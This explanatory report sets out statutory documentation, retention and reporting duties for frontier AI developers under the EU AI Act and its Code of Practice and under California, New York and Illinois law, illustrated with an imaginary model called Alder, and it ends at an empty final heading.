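# Statutory documentation and record-retention duties for frontier AI developers

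## Who the record duties bind, and what kinds of duty there are

Record duties for AI developers are legal requirements to write down how a company built and tested an AI model, and to keep, publish or hand over some of those records. These duties are recent. The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. California enacted its law in September 2025, New York enacted one that December and a rewritten version in March 2026, and Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. China has filing and logging rules for services offered to the public. The United States has no federal law of this kind, and the Trump administration has opposed the state laws, as the think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts.

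Records matter for later accountability because the developer holds nearly all the evidence about its own tests and choices. Anyone can query a released model, but hardly anyone outside the company can see which dangerous abilities its staff tested for, which version they tested, what they left out of the published account, or who argued against release. Evidence is also lost as the company changes the model and staff leave. A test rerun two years later on a successor gives little information about what the company knew when it made its decision. If only the company's own staff use a model, outsiders may not know that it exists. The California legislature made a similar argument in the findings that open its statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It found that some developers report too little, or too inconsistently, to protect the public, so reporting has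 to be mandatory. A record that an interested party writes about itself is weak evidence alone, but it commits that party to a dated account, which investigators can check against logs, messages and testimony.

### Frontier developers in the three states

California's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use nearly the same definitions. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in total. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which adjust how an existing model behaves.

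A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has begun to. In California and New York, a developer qualifies once it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so it can have duties before the model is finished. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A small laboratory therefore counts as large if its corporate group's revenue exceeds that amount.

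Large developers must do most of the paperwork. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in revenue and no wealthy parent company trains a model above the threshold. California requires it to publish a short transparency report when it releases the model and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It does not have to write a frontier AI framework (a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk) or publish summaries of its risk assessments.

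New York's law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research. As amended, the law has no computing-cost test, and it sets the same catastrophe threshold as California's, at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) instead describes New York's law as requiring more than $100 million in computing costs and setting a catastrophe threshold of 100 people. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, lists the computing and revenue thresholds among the March amendment's changes.

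Lawyers disagree about how close the three laws come to a single regime. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The first description is more accurate about who is bound. The laws differ in the duties they impose. For example, only Illinois requires an annual outside audit, and California allows 15 days to report an incident, while the other two states allow 72 hours.

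A more serious doubt is whether computing power is a good test. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that when EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training, the first stage of training, took 90–99% of all training computation, and more of it reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now also rely on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and on data that other models generate. These methods can use a lot of computation that the rules often don't count. The state definitions include reinforcement learning but don't mention the computation a larger "teacher" model uses to produce training data. A very capable model could therefore stay under 10^26, and its developer would owe no transparency report for it. California's legislature anticipated some drift of this kind and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend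 each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, and to consider whether outsiders could verify who falls under them.

### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The EU Act regulates models and systems separately. A model is the trained component, and a system is the working product built around it, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The main duties for both fall on the provider, which is whoever develops the model or system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act also places some duties on the deployer, meaning whoever uses a system professionally.

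*Article 18* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the definition of a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many kinds of downstream product. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The state laws have no such exclusion, so a model counts as a frontier model from its training onward, whether or not anyone sells it.

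Within this group, the Act places extra safety duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider may contest this by arguing that its model lacks the relevant capabilities, and the European Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to carry systemic risk in Europe but would not be a frontier model in California. The lower threshold also covers many more models as computing gets cheaper. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

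High-risk AI systems are a separate category that does not depend on computing power. A system can qualify through its use in a sensitive area listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education, credit scoring or policing. It can also qualify if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU rules on goods such as medical devices, lifts or toys. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an EU amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this second route. Software that serves only for convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

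A frontier developer can come under the high-risk rules directly, for example by selling a hiring tool built on its own model. It can also take on duties when a customer turns its general system into a high-risk one. The customer then becomes the provider, and the developer must give it technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. The developer avoids this only if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

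### Five separate duties

The phrase "record-keeping" can cover five different obligations:

- creating a record, which means writing down something that might otherwise never exist on paper;
- keeping it, which means not destroying it before a stated time has passed;
- publishing it;
- handing it to an authority, on a schedule or on request;
- preserving it for litigation, which means suspending the deletion of anything that may be evidence in a lawsuit or an investigation.

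An imaginary case shows how much these duties differ. Suppose a company has trained a model called Alder, and two of its staff spend a week testing whether Alder will help a novice break into a hospital's computers. Alder helps in 6 of 50 attempts. The company adds a filter and repeats the test, and Alder helps in 1 of 50. The company then releases the model.

A law could require only that the two testers write up both rounds, including their method and results. The company could then delete the write-up the day after release. A law could instead require the company to keep its test reports for five years. But if the testers gave their results aloud in a meeting, there would be no report to keep, so a company worried about embarrassing files would have some reason to prefer meetings. If the law required only publication, the company might post a paragraph stating that it had tested Alder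 for hacking ability and found the remaining risk acceptable. It could leave out the figure of 6 in 50 and discard the test transcripts. Under a duty to hand over information, the company might give a state office a fuller, confidential summary that the public would never see.

Unlike the other four kinds of duty, preservation begins with a dispute. If the hospital sues, or if the company can see a lawsuit coming, the company must stop deleting relevant material, including chat messages and draft reports that no AI statute required anyone to write. The duty does not cover material the company had already deleted in the ordinary course of business. It applies regardless of the five-year retention period, so if the dispute begins in year four, the company cannot throw the file away in year five.

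Laws combine these duties in different ways. California requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Developers need not publish these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. California's five-year retention rule covers only what a developer has blacked out of a published document. In the EU, Article 18 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their files and make them available to national authorities on request, but not to publish them. If a provider concludes that its system is used in a listed area but poses too little risk to count as high-risk, it must document that assessment before launch, and authorities can ask to see it.

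The preservation duty mostly comes from outside AI law. In American courts it arises under general rules of procedure once a party can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and New York's statute leaves duties under other laws in place. The closest provision in the EU Act is a 2026 amendment that allows the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, to order an operator to retain all data and documents the Office needs to assess compliance. This power applies to the AI systems the Office supervises, chiefly those whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying model. As written, it does not cover a model supplied on its own.

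The distinctions also affect penalties. In New York, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one when a large developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The same statute requires the developer to keep the unredacted copy of a published document, but does not include failure to keep it in that list of violations.

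### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, California's law and the EU rules on general-purpose models apply. The New York law and the first part of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Parties bound | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of these models, with extra duties where there is systemic risk | 2 August 2025; enforcement by the Commission from 2 August 2026 |
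| EU AI Act, high-risk systems in listed areas (Annex III) | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems under product law (Annex I) | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | 1 January 2027; framework and annual audit from 1 January 2028 |

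Under the Illinois law, a large developer must file a statement identifying itself to the state from 2027, when whistleblower protections also take effect. The framework and audit requirements begin in 2028. The bill as it stood before final passage set no separate start date for the duty to publish transparency reports, so that duty would also begin in 2027. A large developer would then have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois did not yet require, though California already does.

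Under Article 113 of the EU Act, the rules for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025, but the power to fine their providers applies only from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The 2026 amendment changed other parts of Article 113 but not these dates.

The regulation postponed the AI Act's high-risk regime. The European Union adopted it on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July, nine days before the rules for listed areas were due to apply. According to its recitals, technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers the whole block of the Act that contains the duties to draw up technical documentation, log events, and keep the documentation and logs. For systems under product law, these duties may also be reduced before they take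 effect, because the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product rules protect people equally well and can apply instead of the AI Act's requirements.

The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are lawfully on the market before their date of application, unless their design later changes significantly. If a single unit is sold before that date, the exemption covers all later units of the same type and model. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 and then left unchanged could remain on sale for years without the file that an identical tool launched a month later would need. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

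## Technical documentation under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models to write technical documentation for each system or model. Providers of general-purpose models must also give some of this information to companies that build on their models. A developer that sells a hiring tool built on its own general-purpose model must document both the tool and the model.

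### The file for a high-risk system

The European Commission's *Article 11* reproduces the basic rule as amended in 2026. The provider must complete the technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into use, and must keep it up to date. The documentation has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data quality and human oversight. It must be clear enough for national authorities and notified bodies (outside organisations that assess some products before sale) to check. If the system is part of a regulated product such as a lift, the provider prepares a single set of documentation covering both the AI Act and the product's own rules.

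The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists nine items that the file must contain, where they apply to the system:

1. A general description, including the system's purpose, version, hardware, user interface and instructions for deployers.
2. An account of how the provider built it: the development steps, any pre-trained components from other companies, the design choices, architecture, computing resources, training data, oversight measures, planned later changes, tests and cybersecurity.
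3. Its capabilities and limitations, including its accuracy for particular groups of people and the foreseeable ways it could harm health, safety or fundamental rights.
4. An explanation of why the performance metrics suit this system.
5. A detailed description of the risk management system.
6. The changes the provider has made during the system's life.
7. The harmonised standards (officially recognised European technical standards) that the provider applied, or what it did instead.
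8. A copy of the declaration in which the provider states that the system conforms to EU law.
9. The plan for monitoring the system's performance after sale.

Item 2 is the most useful for reconstructing a decision. The provider must record its key design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and any trade-offs it made in choosing how to comply with the Act. It must also include test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Suppose a hiring tool rejects older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones, and the provider gives up some accuracy to narrow the gap. The file should contain that choice, the reason for it and the signed test reports.

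Article 9 of the Act makes the test results more informative because it requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. An inspector who has the thresholds and the dated reports can check whether the provider changed the thresholds after a bad result. But the only trade-offs item 2 covers concern technical ways of meeting the Act's requirements. A choice between launching now and testing for another month doesn't clearly qualify, and nothing in the annex requires a record of who opposed the launch.

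Article 17, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also requires a company to document its own quality management system in written policies, procedures and instructions. These must cover the company's compliance strategy, its methods for design and quality control, the tests it runs and how often, the technical specifications it applies, and its handling of data. They must also cover risk management, monitoring after sale, incident reporting, contact with authorities, record-keeping and resources, and include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Banks and other financial institutions can meet most of these requirements by following the governance rules that already apply to them under EU financial law.

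The quality documents are useful mainly for comparison with the technical file. If a company's procedures require a bias test every quarter and the file contains only one report, from two years ago, an inspector can see the gap without knowing anything about machine learning. An inspector can also use the accountability framework to identify who was responsible for an approval, but not what that person decided in a particular case.

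### The documents for a general-purpose model

Point (a) of Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a model's provider to keep technical documentation that it can give to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Point (b) requires the provider to make information available to downstream providers, meaning companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. This information must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and allow them to meet their own legal duties, although the provider may protect its trade secrets.

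Section 1 of the annex for authorities, which the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* reproduces, applies to every general-purpose model whose provider owes this documentation. It starts with a general description:

- the tasks the model is for and the kinds of system it can go into;
- the acceptable use policy;
- the release date and methods of distribution;
- the architecture and number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets);
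- the format of inputs and outputs;
- the licence.

The provider must describe how others can integrate the model, how it was designed and trained, and why the provider made its key design choices. The provider must say where its data came from, how much there was, how it selected and cleaned the data, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and biases. It must also state the computing resources, training time and energy consumption. The level of detail may vary with the model's size and risk. For models with systemic risk, Section 2 adds evaluation strategies and results. Signatories of the Code of Practice report these mainly through the Model Report.

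Downstream companies get less information. The European Commission's *Annex XII* repeats the general description and adds practical details, such as the maximum input size and how the model works with other software. It covers the type, origin and curation of data, but leaves out the reasons for design choices, the computing resources, the energy figures and the checks for bias. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model must explain the tool's design in its own Annex IV file, but Annex XII gives it no right to know why the model's developer made its choices.

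Annex XI also has no equivalent of the signed and dated test reports in Annex IV. Article 53 requires a model's documentation to include the results of its evaluation, but Section 1 of the annex doesn't specify any. Providers of models without systemic risk have to work out from the article alone which results to include.

### The Code of Practice and its form

Most developers don't have to invent a format for these documents, because they can follow the voluntary Code of Practice. Its Transparency chapter, introduced in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), turns the two model duties into three measures. Under Article 53, a provider can use the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, and a provider that follows neither must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. According to the European Commission's *The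 Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Measure 1.1 requires signatories to have all the information in the Model Documentation Form ready when a model goes on the market. They can fill in the Form or record the same information in another way. They must update it as the model changes and keep the earlier versions for ten years.

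Ticks beside each field show who may receive the answer. The AI Office gets the most precise figures, including the total parameter count and training computation to two significant figures. National authorities get the parameter count as a range and the computation only to the nearest power of ten. Downstream companies get the parameter range, the intended uses, the types and sources of data, and the curation methods. They also get some fields that authorities don't, such as the hardware and software needed to run the model. They don't get the "Decision rationale" field, the description of the training process, or the account of how the provider screened its data for illegal material.

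A signatory provides these answers from the Form only when the AI Office requests them, either on its own initiative or for a national authority. The request may cover only the items strictly necessary for the task.

Under Measure 1.2, signatories must publish contact details for information requests and should give downstream companies the fields marked for them without waiting to be asked. A downstream company can request more information if it needs this to understand how the model's abilities and limitations affect its product, or to comply with the Act. The signatory must reply within 14 days unless there are exceptional circumstances, and can still protect trade secrets. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) applies the 14-day limit to downstream documentation in general, but the measure applies it to these additional requests. The AI Office sets a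 deadline for each of its own requests.

The 14-day route matters because the Form has no field for test results, even among the items for downstream companies. A company that wants to know how often a model invents medical facts would have to ask the provider. If the provider refuses, the company can complain to the European Commission, whose *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the channel. The complainant must identify itself and explain the alleged breach. The Commission promises to handle complaints confidentially, but some companies may hesitate to complain about a supplier they depend on.

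Under Measure 1.3, signatories must control the documents for quality and integrity, retain them as evidence of compliance and protect them from "unintended alterations". That wording clearly covers a corrupted file or an accidental overwrite, but less clearly covers a manager deliberately rewriting an awkward entry. The duty to keep earlier versions can help reveal such a change, as can the Form's fields for the version number and date of the last update. Signatories normally supply the most recent version, so an investigator who wants to know what the company wrote at launch should ask for the older one.

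Even then, the investigator has to trust that the older version is genuine. A company could prove this by giving an outside party a cryptographic hash of the document on the day of release. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. The Form has a field for a hash of the model, as one way to show that a copy is authentic, but none for a hash of the documentation. The Code encourages signatories to follow established protocols and technical standards but does not name any.

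### Filling in the form for an imaginary model

Take Alder, the imaginary model from the previous section, which its developer tested twice for hacking ability, before and after adding a filter. Suppose there had been an earlier dispute. Two researchers wanted to remove exploit code, meaning programs that take advantage of security flaws, from Alder's training data. Early experiments suggested that removing it would make Alder slightly worse at fixing insecure software. The head of product refused, mainly because the work would have delayed training by seven weeks. The company might complete the Form like this:

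| Field | Alder's entry | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Total model size | 4.2 × 10^11 parameters | AI Office; the others see "100B–500B" |
| Number of data points | 1.2 × 10^13 tokens (pieces of text) for training | AI Office; national authorities see 1 × 10^13 |
| Computation used for training | 3.1 × 10^25 operations | AI Office; national authorities see 10^25 |
| Intended uses | Programming help, translation and office work | All three |
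| Data curation methodologies | We removed duplicates, advertisements and spam. We kept published security research, including exploit code. | All three |
| Decision rationale | We kept exploit code because removing it reduced performance on defensive security tasks. | AI Office and national authorities |

A criminal later uses Alder to attack a clinic, and the AI Office requests these entries. They show that the company knew about the exploit code and chose to keep it for a stated technical reason, which would contradict any claim that the code was included by accident. The Office can also check whether the figures are consistent. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and 6 × 4.2 × 10^11 × 1.2 × 10^13 is about 3.0 × 10^25, close to the reported total. A national authority couldn't do this check with any precision, because it sees only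 a size range and rounded figures.

The Office doesn't learn about the seven weeks. The "Decision rationale" entry is true but omits the main reason, the researchers' objection, the date of the decision and the name of the person who made it. The field is for "how and why key design choices were made in model training". A strict regulator might argue that "how" includes who decided and which options they rejected. But the recommended length for the whole field is 200 words, so a company with ten key choices would have about 20 words for each. The company also decides which choices are key.

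The field doesn't cover the decision to release Alder after the second test, because that wasn't a choice about training. The Form also has no field for the filter or the results of the two hacking tests. Alder was trained with more than 10^25 operations, so it is presumed to carry systemic risk, and its developer would have to provide evaluation results under Section 2 of Annex XI. A smaller model's developer could complete every field without disclosing any safety test. The AI Office may request information beyond the Form, and the entry on exploit code would at least give it a reason to ask for the underlying experiments and messages.

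### Model makers, fine-tuners and open models

A developer that makes only a model must prepare Annex IV documentation if it puts a high-risk system on the market under its own name, but not merely because a customer uses the model for something sensitive. Under Article 25, a customer can take over as provider by turning a general system into a high-risk one, putting its name on an existing high-risk system, or substantially modifying one. The original developer must then help with documentation unless it clearly ruled out high-risk use.

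Article 25 has a separate rule for suppliers of components, and the 2026 text lists AI models among those components. The supplier and the high-risk system's provider must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. This requirement has no exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk use. The maker of a hiring tool could therefore get some of the details that Annex XII leaves out, depending on what it can negotiate.

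Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model may become the provider of the modified version and have to document it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* refers companies to Commission guidelines for deciding whether this applies to them. If it does, a recital in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* limits the fine-tuner's commitments to the modification. Suppose a software firm becomes the provider of a version of Alder that it has tuned on its own code. The firm would name Alder as the source model in its documentation and describe the new data and training, but it wouldn't have to explain why Alder's original data contained exploit code. If the tuned version helps hackers more readily than Alder did, an investigator may need both companies' files to find out why.

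By contrast, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all the obligations of that role, including preparing the complete Annex IV file. The original provider's duty to cooperate is therefore much more important, because the new provider has to document work that someone else did.

The open-source exemption removes both model documentation duties only if the licence allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer publishes the parameters, including the weights, and information on the architecture and on how to use the model. A model with downloadable weights would not qualify if its licence forbade modification. Developers of exempt models still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training content. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so the developer of an open model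 as large as Alder would be presumed to need the full documentation.

Under the Article 53 exemption, developers of smaller open models don't have to document for regulators why they kept a dangerous data source. Anyone can test the published weights, which is impossible with a closed model, but the weights don't reveal the developer's reasons.

The exemption can also leave a downstream company short of information. Article 11 has no open-source exception, so a company that builds a hiring tool on an open model needs a complete Annex IV file even if the model's developer owes it no documentation under Annex XII. The written agreement under Article 25 should fill this gap, because that article's exception for open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. It is hard to see how such an agreement would work when the company has only downloaded the weights and never dealt with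 the developer.

### Simplifications in 2026

The European Union's amending regulation left Article 53 and Annexes IV, XI and XII unchanged. Its simplifications concern high-risk systems and mostly help smaller companies. The Commission must produce a simplified technical documentation form, which small and medium-sized enterprises and "small mid-caps" may use to provide the Annex IV information. Notified bodies must accept the form. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) puts the limits for a small mid-cap at 750 employees and €150 million in turnover. ACT, a trade association that lobbied for smaller firms, lists wider access to the form among the changes it sought. A large frontier developer selling a hiring tool would be too big to use it.

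The amended text also eases quality management duties for some companies. Companies must already scale their quality management systems to their size, and the amendment explicitly extends this to small mid-caps. It also lets all small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked companies meet certain elements of Article 17 in a simplified way, which previously only microenterprises could do. A start-up controlled by a large developer would therefore not qualify for the simplified approach.

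Large companies benefit from a few changes. The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template for the monitoring plan in item 9 of Annex IV by 2 September 2027, instead of imposing a binding one. It must also explain by 1 August 2027 how manufacturers can add the AI Act's requirements to the risk and quality systems they already run under product law. The documentation duties for AI in machinery move out of the AI Act, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery rules by August 2028.

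Since the amendments, companies can be fined if they fail to give a new provider the help that Article 25 requires, or if they break the article's rule on written agreements with suppliers.

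## Safety records for the most capable models under the EU Code of Practice

General-purpose models with systemic risk need safety records as well as ordinary technical documentation. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires their providers to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. A systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on them.

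The article expressly requires written records of only two things: adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm, and serious incidents, with possible remedies. It contains no duty to write down why the company decided to release the model. Section 2 of Annex XI, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, adds three descriptions to the technical documentation:

- the evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for finding limitations;
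- where applicable, the measures for adversarial testing by staff or outsiders, and adaptations such as fine-tuning;
- where applicable, the system architecture, showing how the software components fit together.

The developer of the imaginary model Alder would therefore have to document its two rounds of hacking tests, in which Alder helped a novice in 6 of 50 attempts without a filter and in 1 of 50 with one. The duty to explain why 1 in 50 was low enough appears only in the Code of Practice's chapter on safety and security.

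### The company's framework

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists ten commitments. The first is to adopt a Safety and Security Framework, a company-wide document on how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the condition for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market.

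The acceptance criteria are the most useful part of the Framework for a later investigator, because signatories must commit to them in advance. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, it must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describe the protections a model would need at each tier.

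Suppose Alder's developer sets a hacking tier that a model reaches if it helps novices in more than 10% of attempts without a filter. At that tier, the Framework calls for protections that bring the rate below 5%. Alder reaches the tier, at 12%, and the filter cuts the rate to 2%. That meets the Framework's limit, but the Code also requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in the tests, and 50 attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. If the filtered model's true rate were 9%, the test would still produce at most one success about one time in 20. The company would have to justify its margin or run more attempts.

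The Framework must also include forecasts of when the company will have a model above the highest tier it has reached, with the assumptions behind them. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of the change. If the developer had raised its limit from 5% to 8% the week before releasing Alder, the changelog should show it, and the AI Office could compare the two versions.

At least once every 12 months after release, the company must assess whether it has followed the Framework and whether the Framework is adequate. The assessment must cover any breaches since the previous assessment and the reasons for them. It could therefore be one of the company's most revealing documents, but the Code requires signatories to send the AI Office only the Framework and its updates, so the Office would have to ask for the assessment.

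### The Model Report

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. The signatory explains the result to the AI Office in a Model Report.

The Report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and explain how the company ran and scored the tests. It must also compare the risk when protections are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. Alder's developer would therefore have to report both the 1 in 50 and the 6 in 50. It would also have to attach at least five samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, or more if the Office asked, chosen at random to make it harder to show only the reassuring ones.

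Measure 7.2, headed "Reasons for proceeding", requires three further things:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail;
- a description of how the company decided to proceed, including whether outside parties such as governments influenced the decision, and whether and how independent evaluators did.

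Alder's entry might read: "The filtered model helped in 1 of 50 attempts, below our limit of 5%. This justification would fail if users found a reliable way around the filter. Our release committee approved the launch after reading an outside laboratory's report, which recommended a larger test. We will run that test after launch." This short entry commits the company to several claims that an investigator could check. If a way around the filter then spread online, the company would have to update the Report, because it had named that condition.

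The company must normally attach the independent evaluator's report and explain why it chose that evaluator. If it used no independent evaluator, it must show that one of the Code's two exceptions applied. The duty to attach reports is subject to existing confidentiality obligations, so a contract signed before the tests could keep an unfavourable report out of the file. The company would still have to describe whether and how the evaluator's input affected its decision.

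Competition can also influence a decision to proceed. Some companies' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which apply when a competitor releases a potentially unsafe system and the company considers advancing its own models in response. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office discussed these clauses with signatories in July 2026 and told them to use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A company that relied on one would need to include it in the justification, since otherwise the Report's stated reason for calling the risk acceptable would be wrong.

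The company must give the AI Office the Report by the time it puts the model on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full Report up to 15 business days late. It must first send an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes in the wider risk landscape. In that case the Office would read the justification before most of the evidence, and could later check whether the two matched.

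Companies must normally update the Reports on their most capable models every six months, and sooner if something seriously undermines the original justification. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the new assessment and Report before releasing the change.

Because the Report is tied to a model's release on the market, a model that the company only tests or uses internally would normally not have one. If the company later releases the model, the Report must describe its earlier uses, including any use in developing or checking other models.

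### Who was responsible

Under Commitment 8, the Framework must also describe who is responsible for managing systemic risk. The Code distinguishes four roles and gives examples of who could fill them. A board committee oversees the process. Executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors risk management and must not also run research or products. A head of internal audit, or someone similar, gives the board assurance that the process is adequate. A company that follows this model is presumed to have met the measure on clear responsibilities, but it can choose another suitable structure.

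The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment and includes a detailed checklist for assigning roles. It focuses on the definition of responsibilities because that measure most needs clarification.

The head of product refused to remove exploit code from Alder's training data, mainly to avoid a seven-week delay. If the company followed the model structure when assigning responsibilities, the Framework could show that the same person was responsible for managing the hacking risk. It would also identify the executive who was supposed to monitor that work independently, but it would not record what that executive thought of the exploit code or whether anyone asked for their view.

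Signatories also promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The Code's examples include letting staff challenge decisions about systemic risk, acting on internal reports and not retaliating against people who inform the authorities. None of these examples requires the company to record a challenge or how it responded.

### Serious-incident records

Commitment 9 requires signatories to record and report the dates of a serious incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. They must also report their response and any recommendations for the authorities. Later reports add related patterns, such as near misses, and a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any protections that failed.

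The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| Harm involving the model | Deadline after the company learns of the involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

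If a criminal used a model covered by the Code to break into a clinic, the model's developer would probably have five days to submit an initial report, or two if the attack irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The developer would then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must keep the relevant information for at least five years.

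A recital to the chapter explains that companies can't leave this work until after an incident because the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before they learn of the incident. The recital also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to withhold a report.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information of this kind: how many recent safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and how they changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response.

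### What Measure 10.1 requires companies to keep

Measure 10.1 contains two lists. For each model, signatories must write detailed descriptions of four things, keep them current and supply them if the AI Office asks:

1. the architecture;
2. the way the model fits into AI systems and works with their other software, as far as the company knows;
3. the evaluations that the company ran under the chapter, with their strategies and results;
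4. the safety mitigations.

They must keep this documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The measure then requires them to "keep track of" two more things, so that they can prove to the Office that they followed the Code:

1. the processes, measures and key decisions that form part of their risk assessment and mitigation;
2. their justifications for choosing a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method, if they rely on it to comply.

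The measure sets no retention period for this second list. The company doesn't need to hold the material in one place and may compile it when the Office asks. The Future of Life Institute's overview describes the ten-year rule as covering detailed records of safety and risk management in general. That is broader than the text, where the rule comes directly after the first list and before the second. A regulator could argue for the broader reading, since the chapter says its measures should be read in light of their purpose, but the wording would support a company that deleted its notes on a key decision after three years.

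The AI Office receives some of this information without asking and has to request the rest:

| Record | How the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|
| Framework and updates | Within five business days of approval |
| Framework assessment, including breaches | No duty to send it |
| Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts an interim version |
| Serious-incident reports | By the deadlines above |
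| Architecture, integration, evaluations and mitigations in detail | On request |
| Key decisions and justifications for methods | On request, and the company may compile them then |

The Model Report and the first list in Measure 10.1 both cover evaluations and mitigations, but only the Report must include the reasons for proceeding. The chapter sets no retention period for the Report, although the Office will have its own copy. Signatories must publish summaries of the Framework and Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

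### How close this comes to a decision record

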